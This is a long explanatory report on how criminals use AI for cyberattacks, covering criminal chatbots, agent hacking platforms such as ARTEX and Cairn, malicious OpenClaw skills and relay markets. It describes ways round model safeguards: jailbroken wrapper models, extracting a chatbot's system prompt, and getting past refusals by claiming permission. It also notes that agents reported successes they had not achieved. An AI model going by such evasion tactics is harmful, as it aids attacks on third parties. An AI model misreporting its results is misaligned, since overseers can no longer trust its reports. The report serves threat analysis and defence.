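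Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. One man with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic from the nearly 2,000 Android televisions he seemed to control. The model began to resist as his purpose became clearer, but it had already built the basic tool. He then had to keep persuading it to fix problems he could not fix himself.

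Another user knew a great deal about bulk email but much less about software. AI built him a large mailing platform, but its messages failed an authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them. Much of the work in those sessions was fixing problems that the AI's earlier changes had caused. Skilled attackers did far better, and some built whole systems for finding unknown flaws.

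Anthropic can also see attackers who never expose a server. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), studies 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model and product could contribute, and the actual or potential harm.

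Most of the accounts (80%) had misused Claude Code. Most of the activity was preparation. For example, 560 of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine in a victim's network to others. Attackers who leave most of a break-in to an agent therefore seem unusual, even among the people Anthropic bans. However, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

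That increase is hard to interpret. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring could also contribute, because it gives more points for coding assistants and APIs than for a plain chatbot, although Guru and colleagues found that risk profiles hardly differed between the products. A high score also does not mean that an attack worked. They add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so that an account can rank high even when they know of no victim.

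Guru and colleagues found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, or about 8% of the variation), and they conclude that skill is a poor guide to how much an attacker gains from AI. The apparent conflict with Talos arises partly because their score measures how worrying the use of the model was, while Talos looked at how well the resulting tools worked. A novice can ask for something very dangerous and still end up with a tool that keeps breaking. Also, Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and it may be hard to tell a user's skill from the agent's when the agent does most of the work.

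Public reports cover more companies and products. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) introduced *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a ledger of attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credibly seem to have. By November 17, 2026, the ledger listed 289 operations. It grades 146 as confirmed, which requires direct evidence such as recovered prompts or a model supplier's records. Another 110 rest on a credible inference, and 33 are only suspected.

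The number of entries rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. AI carried out some of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases, but in 197 of the 289 total cases it only assisted a person. Many of the early entries are frauds with cloned voices or faked video calls, which have little to do with coding assistants.

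The ledger includes only attacks that someone noticed and chose to publish, a limitation noted in its introduction. Security companies have a reason to publicise attacks that involve AI, and they now look for them more carefully, so the count could rise faster than the number of attacks. Many attacks never become public. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. The ledger is good evidence that such attacks now occur regularly, but it does not show what share of all attacks they make up or how many would have failed without AI.

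### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

None of this evidence includes the comparison group needed to measure uplift. The largest published experiment on novices doing hands-on work with AI was in biology, not hacking. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

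Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no written procedures. The main measure was how many participants completed a core series of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

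Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial gives little information about the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

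The study found some signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the later tasks, a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI gave no help.

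Participants began with models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The trial ended before Anthropic released either of the Claude models in the OALABS and Aur0ra cases. The suppliers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off, so they did not cause the low success rate. Newer models might help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

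### Why software differs from bench work

In the OALABS case, Claude did the work itself and the attacker only had to name a target. The laboratory participants had to carry out the model's advice by hand, and some of the skills they needed, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Lab work also lacks the quick feedback that lets an agent correct its own code. Cells may take days to die, and their death does not show what went wrong. The models in the trial often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices could not easily spot the errors. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

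Attackers can also choose easier targets. An attacker who tried 700 addresses with a 2% success rate would break into 14 and could ignore the rest. Participants in the trial could repeat a task as often as time allowed, but could not swap it for an easier one.

Part of the contrast comes from the kind of evidence. The hacking cases became known because the attackers had some success, whereas the trial also counted everyone who failed. If researchers gave coding assistants to a random half of a group of novices and asked all of them to break into test networks, the average gain might be much smaller than the OALABS case suggests. In biology, cells would still take days to grow, but the gap could narrow if agents gain control of automated laboratory equipment, because they could then carry out procedures and read the results themselves.

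## Criminal chatbots built on other companies' models

The attackers in the OALABS and Aur0ra cases used ordinary coding assistants and lied about what they were doing. Other criminals pay for a chatbot whose seller promises it will never refuse. The best documented of these chatbots is Xanthorox, which its developer announced on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and was advertising on darknet forums by February 2025.

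The seller claimed to have built five models without using GPT, Llama or Claude, and to run them all on private servers, according to the security company Varonis and SC Media's *AI tool for cybercrime claims advanced capabilities without jailbreaks*. If this had been true, no AI company could have seen the customers' requests or cut them off. Access cost $300 a month, payable in cryptocurrency. The seller also ran a YouTube channel with tutorials, described the product as a tool for ethical hacking, and threatened to ban anyone who used it to make phishing sites.

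### What Trend Micro and Google found

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of the security company Trend Micro tested Xanthorox and report in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* that it wrote clear, usable code for two malicious tasks. But it could not reach the internet, so it was little help in researching a target, and it did not know about fairly recent security flaws.

When asked for its standing instructions, the chatbot printed them. They told the model to disregard moral constraints and to play a flirtatious woman. Its fine-tuning seemed to serve the same two purposes and to add nothing about hacking. Jailbreaking the model this way was odd for a seller who supposedly owned it, since anyone with the weights can start from a version that doesn't refuse. It makes more sense if the model belongs to someone else.

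The chatbot Xanthorox named Google's Gemini Pro when asked repeatedly what it was. Sancho and colleagues inferred that the version was 1.0 from the amount of text the chatbot claimed it could handle at once. I wouldn't put much weight on that inference, because models often get facts about themselves wrong. But Google confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its policies.

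In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that several commercial AI products, including Gemini, powered Xanthorox. The seller had combined them with free software: the chat interfaces LibreChat and Open WebUI, the coding agent Crush, and Hexstrike AI, which gives models access to security tools. MCP servers connected the parts, as they had for GTG-1002. Google disabled every account and developer project it had tied to the product. Google's description of a service with working tools doesn't quite match the limited chatbot Trend Micro tested. The product may have changed, or the tools may have belonged to a version Trend Micro's researchers couldn't try.

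### Identifying the model under a product

Asking a chatbot what model it runs on is the easiest way to find out, but also the least reliable. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an academic study of criminal AI services sold in 2023, used more reliable methods. Some sellers delivered source code, which named the model. In other cases, the researchers monitored the traffic between the product's website and its server. Requests from one service, EscapeGPT, contained the name of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo beside a setting called "jailbreak".

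For three services where such clues were not conclusive, they compared writing styles. They sent the same 20 prompts to six candidate models many times, collected 15,114 answers, and trained a classifier to identify which model had produced each one. Its precision and recall were both 0.87, so about 87% of its attributions were right and it correctly identified about 87% of each model's answers. The classifier can only assign answers to the six candidates, so it would mislabel a product that ran on any other model.

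The model supplier usually has the best evidence, because it can connect accounts and payments with requests. For example, an investigator could type an unusual phrase into the chatbot and ask the supplier to search its logs for that phrase.

Researchers' confidence about which model a product runs on varies a lot. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers at the security company ThreatDown used two independent methods to trace the chatbot Kriminal.ai to xAI's Grok. Sophos, another security company, has only low confidence that the product Luciferus runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026).

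| Product | Advertised price | Probable model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | €109 a month | GPT-J (open-weight) | Unconfirmed reports, cited by Unit 42 |
| EscapeGPT (2023) | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | Traffic and writing style |
| Xanthorox (2024) | $300 a month | Gemini and others | Google's investigation |
| Kriminal.ai (2026) | Up to $99 | Grok | Two methods, by ThreatDown |
| Luciferus (2026) | $35 to $75 a month | Qwen (open-weight) | Sophos, with low confidence |

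### From WormGPT to the market of 2026

WormGPT, which made this kind of chatbot famous, appeared in mid-2023. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned an existing model on malware data. A forum member later said that WormGPT passed requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached. Lin and colleagues could not check either claim because they paid for WormGPT but never received access.

They did find two cryptocurrency addresses that took in $28,325 for WormGPT between July 20 and September 12, 2023. There were 84 payments, so at most 84 customers paid through these addresses, which is few for such a notorious product. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a security company's overview of the market, dates WormGPT's closure to August, so some of the later buyers may have paid for a service that no longer existed.

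The WormGPT name survived as a brand. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold as WormGPT and found that one ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. FraudGPT, which appeared the same summer as the original WormGPT, offered help with every stage of a fraud, from collecting data on targets to writing the scam script. Rapid7 describes later versions of FraudGPT as wrappers around jailbroken commercial models. By January 2025, forum members were discussing GhostGPT, a chatbot that customers used through Telegram. One member thought it was a jailbroken ChatGPT, but GhostGPT has had little independent testing.

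By 2026, some criminal chatbots were no longer hidden. Kriminal.ai is on the open web and appears in Google search results, and its cryptocurrency checkout imitates that of the payment company Stripe. Its dashboard claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, unverified figures that come to only about eight messages per user. Other products, such as KawaiiGPT, are free or nearly free. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found that many developers put advertisements in a free version and charge for extras such as image generation, much as legitimate software companies do.

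Buyers mostly pay to avoid refusals, monitoring and technical work. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines forum posts that help explain why buyers want to avoid monitoring. Participants generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, but they also worried that criminal chatbots might be police traps or contain back doors for stealing from customers. Xanthorox's customers had another reason to worry, because the product was sold as private but was sending requests to Google.

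No one has a reliable figure for how many of these products are scams. Lin and colleagues paid for ten services in 2023 and received seven. The other three, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, never arrived. Ten purchases is a tiny sample, and the three sellers may have kept the money without delivering because the researchers seemed suspicious, which is why another seller refused to deal with them. However, forum users also reported scams involving WormGPT and FraudGPT. The proportion would be higher if it included working products that sellers misdescribed, such as Xanthorox.

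### New capability or less friction?

Xanthorox's buyers seem to have been paying for fewer refusals. Its fine-tuning added no technical knowledge, so its skill came from the underlying model, and without web access it could do less than the same model with a search tool. It would have given usable answers to a buyer who kept running into refusals, but almost nothing new to one who already knew how to get past Gemini's safeguards. The recovered logs showed that attackers could usually overcome a refusal by claiming to have permission, so the price of $300 a month looks high for what Xanthorox added.

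Criminals can also switch to a free model without safeguards. Cisco Talos saw one attacker do so after a model refused a task, and the second model completed it. But *LLM attack workflows*, by the Italian security company Cyberoo, describes forum users complaining that uncensored models write convincing code that calls nonexistent functions and libraries.

The services performed poorly in the most thorough independent test, by Lin and colleagues. Across nine services, the share of responses containing malicious code that compiled (passed the basic check needed before it can run) ranged from 5% to 67%, and higher prices did not mean better results. When asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system, the services produced 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. About a third of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw.

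The phishing emails were no better. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before such models were available. The survey left out sender addresses, which people normally use to spot phishing. More importantly, the services in these tests ran on models of the GPT-3.5 generation or older, so their failures are weak evidence of how a product running on a 2026 model would perform.

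Researchers have tested newer products much less thoroughly. Sophos asked Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely and received source code, but did not run it. Trend Micro found Xanthorox's code effective, but could not test Agentex, a version that supposedly turns a plain request into a finished malicious program. If Agentex works as advertised, it would save a novice more steps than the chatbot does. No published trial has compared what novices can do with a criminal chatbot and with an ordinary one.

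In November 2025, Google said that the market for these tools had matured and that they could help attackers with little skill or money carry out more frequent and more complex attacks. However, the published evidence is mostly sellers' advertising. Almost every notable product advertised help with phishing, for instance, which is good evidence of what sellers think criminals want but not of whether the help works. In February 2026, Google added that financially motivated criminals had not yet made breakthroughs in developing AI tools. This is consistent with its earlier view, because an unoriginal product can still help a beginner.

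Dupont and colleagues found less enthusiasm among the criminals themselves. They read 163 forum threads from the first seven months of 2025 and concluded that criminal use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity". ChatGPT came up in 32 threads and WormGPT in 13. Some posters were probably undercover analysts, and skilled criminals may keep their best methods to themselves, so the forums could understate serious use.

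Google is probably right about fraud, where a tool that writes and translates messages saves work even for someone with no technical skill. Dupont and colleagues also saw more promising new uses in scams than in malware. The case that criminal chatbots have made unskilled people more capable of break-ins remains weak. The man in the OALABS logs used coding assistants rather than criminal chatbots.

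### The supplier's power to intervene

When a model supplier closes a wrapper's accounts, all of the wrapper's customers lose access at once. Closing Cursor's accounts would have cut off mostly innocent programmers, but almost everyone who loses access to a criminal chatbot was a customer of a service that breaks the supplier's rules.

The threat of closure can also make the product worse. Sancho and colleagues suspect that Xanthorox lacked web access because Google might have noticed and blocked visits to malicious sites. This is a guess, but the seller had a reason to keep customers from attracting attention.

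Suppliers sometimes shut down such services unintentionally. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models on January 4, 2024.

A seller who loses one account can open another, buy stolen keys or change suppliers. Changing suppliers is easier for a product like Xanthorox, which already uses several. Rapid7 still listed Xanthorox among the main criminal AI tools in June 2026, four months after Google announced it had disabled the accounts. It is unclear which models the product was using by then.

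Open-weight models would remove the supplier's power altogether. Flashpoint, which sells intelligence about criminal forums, claims in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) that criminals shifted to running modified models on their own machines in the first half of 2026. It says they now have less need to ask for help or buy access on forums, so defenders see less of what they are doing.

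Flashpoint's evidence for this is hard to assess. The company counted more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI, but posts are only indirect evidence of what people do on private machines, and it gives no figure for how many attackers run their own models. Rapid7's overview from the same period describes a mixed market in which free tools and stolen access to legitimate services are often still the default at the cheap end. Sancho and colleagues had earlier argued that criminals kept returning to commercial models because local ones could not match them. That argument is weaker now that local models trail commercial ones by months, though the hardware needed to run them remains an obstacle.

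If Luciferus does run on Qwen, Alibaba cannot switch it off, but a hosting company might be able to, and the police could still arrest the seller or seize the servers. Once buyers run the model themselves, there is no service to shut down. Blocking the downloads would also be difficult. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models, points out that they are hard to identify among the vast number of models on sites such as Hugging Face.

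The market would also become a less reliable guide to criminal use of AI. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026), Dupont suggested that defenders track the share of criminal products advertised as using AI, while acknowledging that advertising doesn't measure adoption. If criminals can run a good enough model at home, they have little reason to pay for a chatbot, so advertisements could fall while use keeps rising.

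## Free agent platforms that run on any model

A criminal who runs an open-weight model at home still needs a scaffold before the model can attack anything. GTG-1002 built its own framework, but other attackers can download one. Security engineers publish free penetration-testing platforms, including HexStrike, Strix, PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, so that organisations can test their own networks. During 2026, attackers used several of these platforms to attack other people's networks.

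### What a platform contains

Most of these platforms have similar parts. A technician testing a hospital's own network, for example, enters the addresses to test and a goal. A planner (a model with instructions for dividing up work) turns the goal into tasks and gives them to specialist agents, which survey the systems, check possible flaws or write the report. The specialists are often the same model with different standing instructions and tools, so the number of agents reflects how finely a platform divides the work and is a poor measure of its capability.

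The tools are mostly programs that human testers have used for years. A memory stores what the agents have found, so a discovery on one machine can guide the work on another. Some platforms supply only some of these components. HexStrike, which the seller of Xanthorox also used, is mainly a collection of tools, and the user adds the rest.

SBS News' *한국 금융권 해킹에 등장한 '아르텍스' 결국 공개 중단* describes ARTEX as a program that connects to a language model, which its agents use to analyse a target, plan a way in and run security tools. The download doesn't include a model, but connecting one usually takes only an API address, a key and a model name. Many suppliers and hosting companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, and free gateway programs translate requests for those that don't. A user can then change models by editing those three settings, without changing the tools, instructions or stored findings.

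A weaker model will still make worse plans, and instructions written for one model may work badly with another. But if a supplier bans a user of such a platform, the user may lose only a few minutes and some quality by switching to another model.

### HexStrike, Strix and CyberStrikeAI in East Asia

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker with suspected links to China had used HexStrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker combined HexStrike with Graphiti, a memory system that records facts, the connections between them and how they change over time. This gave the agent a lasting map of the targets' systems, which it could use to choose its next survey tool. Strix's agents looked for security flaws and tested whether they were real.

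Google does not name the model or say whether the attacker got into either organisation. It says the combination "suggests" a move towards searching for weaknesses with little human oversight. That is a reasonable inference from what the tools can do, but Google does not report how much of the work the operator did.

The evidence on CyberStrikeAI is more detailed. TrendAI, the enterprise security business of Trend Micro, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed, which held their target lists, logs and results. On one of them, CyberStrikeAI had divided an operation among 44 agents, which handled everything from the first survey to stealing data and writing reports. The platform could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the agents tested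 at least 19 organisations for flaws, at least 16 of them in Japan, during a short period in October. Each organisation's report had the same format, which is good evidence that the platform ran a fixed process.

Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that TrendAI confirmed serious break-ins at only some of the targets and found no evidence of success at most. TrendAI does not know which models the attackers used. All three servers contained simplified Chinese, but that does not establish who the attackers were or where they worked.

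On a second server, a person had led the attack and used a language model to plan it and write tools. This attacker stole land records, Windows passwords and email from a mapping server that still had its default password, so the attack with 44 agents was not obviously the most productive of the three. TrendAI thinks AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce, but that the work is still to look for poorly secured systems.

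### More than 1,200 websites on one short instruction

The clearest case of agents breaking in without help involves Cairn, a free platform that its developers call a general engine for solving problems. Its author says it was not designed for hacking. The user sets a starting point and an end point, and the agents record their progress from one to the other, according to UA.News' *AI agents helped hack over 100 websites, Norforge says*.

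In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the internet for publicly accessible copies of Cairn. He found about two dozen being used maliciously and watched the agents work. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report, describes the most active user, a Chinese speaker who began using agents to attack online shops in four countries on September 25. The user's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, roughly 60 words in English. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100.

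A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. A hundred of them, one after another, would take 2,300 hours, or more than three months. The campaign had been running for less than a month, so the agents must have worked on several sites at once. They also spent time on attempts that failed. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000, which is $50 per successful break-in and about $4 per site tried. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out that the estimate is not based on a bill. The estimate also leaves out the servers and the attacker's time.

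Fagerland had expected such agents to need some supervision but now thinks they don't. Some of what he saw supports this view. When agents found no weakness in one large company's public application, they searched for its other systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server. But a person still had to set up the platform and choose the kind of target, and someone would have to turn the access into money.

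Reuters reviewed the records itself and identified several victims. The appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a break-in at a site that held only product support information, and two smaller businesses said attackers had compromised them. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating. Most of the other victims did not reply, so the total of more than 100 is based largely on the agents' own records. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude had reported successes it had not achieved, and these agents could have done the same. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took.

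It is also unclear which models the attacker used. The attacker seems to have used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model, but Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so it may have been running on the DeepSeek model.

The attacker in the Unit 42 case had achieved much less with a similar setup, a DeepSeek model running in Hermes, another free agent platform. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) dates that session to May. The later campaign may have had a better model, a better platform or easier targets, but nobody can say how much each mattered without testing both systems on the same sites.

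### OpenClaw and its add-ons

OpenClaw, a free general-purpose agent with extensive access to its user's computer, has even less to do with hacking. People extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

Google saw some attackers experimenting with OpenClaw alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make AI-written attack code more reliable before they used it. Softprom describes an attack on Taiwan in early July, based on a reconstruction by the security company Dream. In that attack, a system built on Hermes and OpenClaw used up to eight agents in twelve waves and extracted material from a government portal.

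OpenClaw's users have also become targets. In early February 2026, VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files, reported malicious packages disguised as OpenClaw skills, with hidden routines that could run the attacker's code on the user's machine. Because OpenClaw has so much access, a malicious skill could download more malware or find and copy private files. Even a legitimate skill can expose passwords if its author handles them carelessly.

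OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub. The scanner analyses what the code does and looks for hidden network connections, malicious programs and unsafe instructions. ClawHub then approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks it. Google calls this an essential layer of defence, but it owns VirusTotal and does not report how many malicious skills the scanner misses.

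Scanning one marketplace does not protect people who install extensions from elsewhere. CrowdStrike, another security company, found criminals using fake OpenClaw extensions and imitation download sites to spread Skrawl, a program that steals information from Macs.

More importantly, these scans look for add-ons that would harm the person who installs them, and do little about a user who wants to harm someone else. Google describes a skill for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real security flaws, which the Chinese platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. The skill gives the model examples of how experienced testers find mistakes in a program's logic, without changing the model's weights. Google saw attackers experimenting with it, but a company could use it the same way to check its own software, so a malware scanner would have no grounds to reject it.

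### ARTEX before and after its author closed it

A Chinese security engineer with the handle Autumn-27 published ARTEX, one such tool, on GitHub on July 26, 2026, and later tried to withdraw it. On September 3, it won a contest that the Chinese company Baidu organised for about 150 teams, according to Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*. The last public version came out on September 24, and an attack on South Korea's Kookmin Bank began three days later.

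At least nine South Korean banks disclosed attacks or appeared in local media reports as targets. Shinhan Bank lost 25,727 customer records. The attacker went through less prominent services, such as one that loan brokers used to track applications, and left the online banking systems alone.

CrowdStrike found ARTEX's settings and Claude Code histories on servers that the attacker had left open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, v4.1-flash, and that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in Claude Code sessions. This is direct evidence that attackers switch models, even inside another company's coding assistant. Reports that the attacker asked "Claude" where to sell Korean data may therefore refer to Claude or to another model running in Claude Code.

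CrowdStrike judged that the attacker had fairly limited technical skill. As in the OALABS case, the attacker asked for a résumé, which described a 26-year-old from Guangdong province. CrowdStrike could not establish that the details were genuine. The man they pointed to denied involvement and said someone had stolen his identity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*. The Korean security company Logpresso found evidence that the suspect had belonged to a group that sells attacks on websites, which would mean he had previous experience in cybercrime if both companies identified the right man.

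On October 8, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings, Autumn-27 announced that ARTEX would become closed source, with no more public versions or support. The GitHub page disappeared, Goh reported in *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*. The developer condemned unauthorised use and accepted no responsibility for it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *被用来网攻韩国银行后 中国开发者将ARTEX转为闭源*.

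The copies remained. On October 20, a security subsidiary of the Japanese company GMO Internet Group said it had confirmed the use of ARTEX in recent attacks on Japanese companies. It had found six servers launching AI-powered attacks, almost exclusively against Japan, but did not say who ran them, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026). In November, JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for coordinating responses to cyberattacks, reported about 1,000 suspected attack servers that had been online since October. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that most of them hosted platforms such as ARTEX. On November 23, Cox's *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026) still described ARTEX as free.

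The closure may still have had some effect. The Japanese count covers suspected servers and does not separate copies downloaded before October 8 from later ones. Experts cited by SBS News thought closing the source could make it harder for new users to get started. Existing users can continue as before, and anyone who understands the code can keep updating it.

### Should such tools be public?

Defenders have strong reasons to use these tools. A company needs to know what weaknesses an attacker would find, and a free platform may help organisations that cannot afford a team of testers. Publishing the code also lets others inspect it and learn to recognise the traffic it generates. Japan's ruling party responded to the attacks by proposing that defenders adopt more AI tools and that regulators help smaller businesses detect attacks, according to ITPro's *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked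 Japan* (2026).

Supporters of publication can also argue that attackers would build such platforms themselves. That is convincing for groups like GTG-1002, but less so for attackers with limited skill, who gain the most from software that somebody else has written and tested.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and a small company that runs ARTEX may not have the staff to do so, whereas an attacker needs only one flaw at one of a thousand companies. But a fix protects against every attacker who would have used that flaw, and defenders can test from inside the network with full permission. The weaknesses TrendAI saw were mostly outdated systems, exposed control panels and default passwords. Ordinary maintenance would remove many of these, but an organisation may not know they exist until someone looks.

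The argument therefore depends heavily on who uses the tools. Investigators count attackers' servers, but nobody has published a comparable count of companies that used ARTEX to find and fix their own flaws. It is also unclear how much the platforms added to the number of attacks. ITPro cites the Japanese company Macnica, which counted 119 attacks on Japan by October 6, 2026, compared with 86 in all of 2025. About 81 of the 119 had come since July, the month ARTEX appeared. But the count is not limited to attacks that used AI, and attackers also had tools other than these platforms.

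### Who could intervene

A tool's author has the most control over it before publishing it. Autumn-27 could have given ARTEX only to known security companies, or required proof that the user controlled the target. Once the source code is public, a competent user can delete such a check. A written warning is even weaker. According to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), a warning on ARTEX's page stated that the tool was for learning and local research and should not be used on live systems.

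A code host can remove copies that the author cannot reach. On GitHub, other users' public copies of a project, called forks, normally stay online when the owner deletes the original or makes it private. GitHub could search for them, take them down and close the accounts of people who repost them. But since 2021 its rules have expressly allowed security tools with both defensive and offensive uses, while letting it restrict material that directly supports attacks causing harm. (Export rules on intrusion software largely exempt code that anyone can download.)

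Removal by the host works best in the first days, before many people have copies, but that is also when there is the least evidence of misuse. ARTEX was public for two months before the attack on Kookmin Bank. By the time the case for removing it was strong, attackers could keep using their own copies or get one from another site.

An add-on marketplace such as ClawHub has a similar choice. It could require publishers to identify themselves, which would help trace people who post malware. It could also refuse skills meant for breaking into systems, but that would turn away security professionals as well, and attackers could still install a skill from a file.

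The model supplier can act while the platform is in use if the attacker relies on a hosted model, because the supplier can see the requests. A public platform may be easier to recognise than a private one, because its standing instructions are also public and every unmodified copy may send much the same text. But a hospital testing its own systems would send that text too. To distinguish the hospital from an attacker, the supplier would need to know who the customer is and whether the target had agreed. That was probably difficult in the ARTEX case because, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026), the attacker likely reached DeepSeek's model through a proxy or reseller.

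The supplier also has to act quickly. Google reported in September that criminals using an autonomous multi-agent system had compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). Detecting a campaign within two weeks, as happened with GTG-1002, can help prevent the next one, but only an automatic block could interrupt a campaign that lasts a few hours.

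An attacker can avoid model suppliers altogether by running an open-weight model, and may not need their own hardware to do so. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group linked to China, broke into other organisations' cloud accounts and ran an open-weight model there. If so, the group used its victims' computing power, and no model supplier saw the requests. In such a case, the cloud company and the account owner are better placed to notice the attacker than the makers of the model or the agent platform.

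## Resellers and stolen keys as a way to blocked models

Proxies and resellers like the one the Korean bank attacker probably used also serve more ordinary customers. The best-documented market for them grew up around developers in China who want Claude or ChatGPT, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell there. Opening an Anthropic account requires a foreign phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching billing address. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve any business that is more than half owned by companies from an unsupported country.

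The demand comes largely from programmers. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers at several technology companies in China preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

### The relay market

Chinese users call a relay service a "transfer station". The customer's coding assistant sends requests to the relay's server outside China instead of directly to Anthropic. The relay forwards them through its pool of accounts and takes payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

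*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the businesses on either side of the relay server. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk. Other sellers supply them with phone numbers, payment cards, and sometimes real people to pass an identity check. The relay operator spreads requests over the accounts and replaces those that Anthropic closes. The customers include individual developers, companies, makers of other applications, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell on the shopping site Taobao. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so if Anthropic closes one relay's accounts, the merchants can supply another relay and the customers can move to it.

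Starting a relay seems to take little money or expertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the German security research centre CISPA, identified 17 relays. Eleven ran on open-source software for managing API keys, mainly one program and its offshoot. Individuals with no verifiable identity operated 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared.

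### Mostly ordinary developers, and some spies

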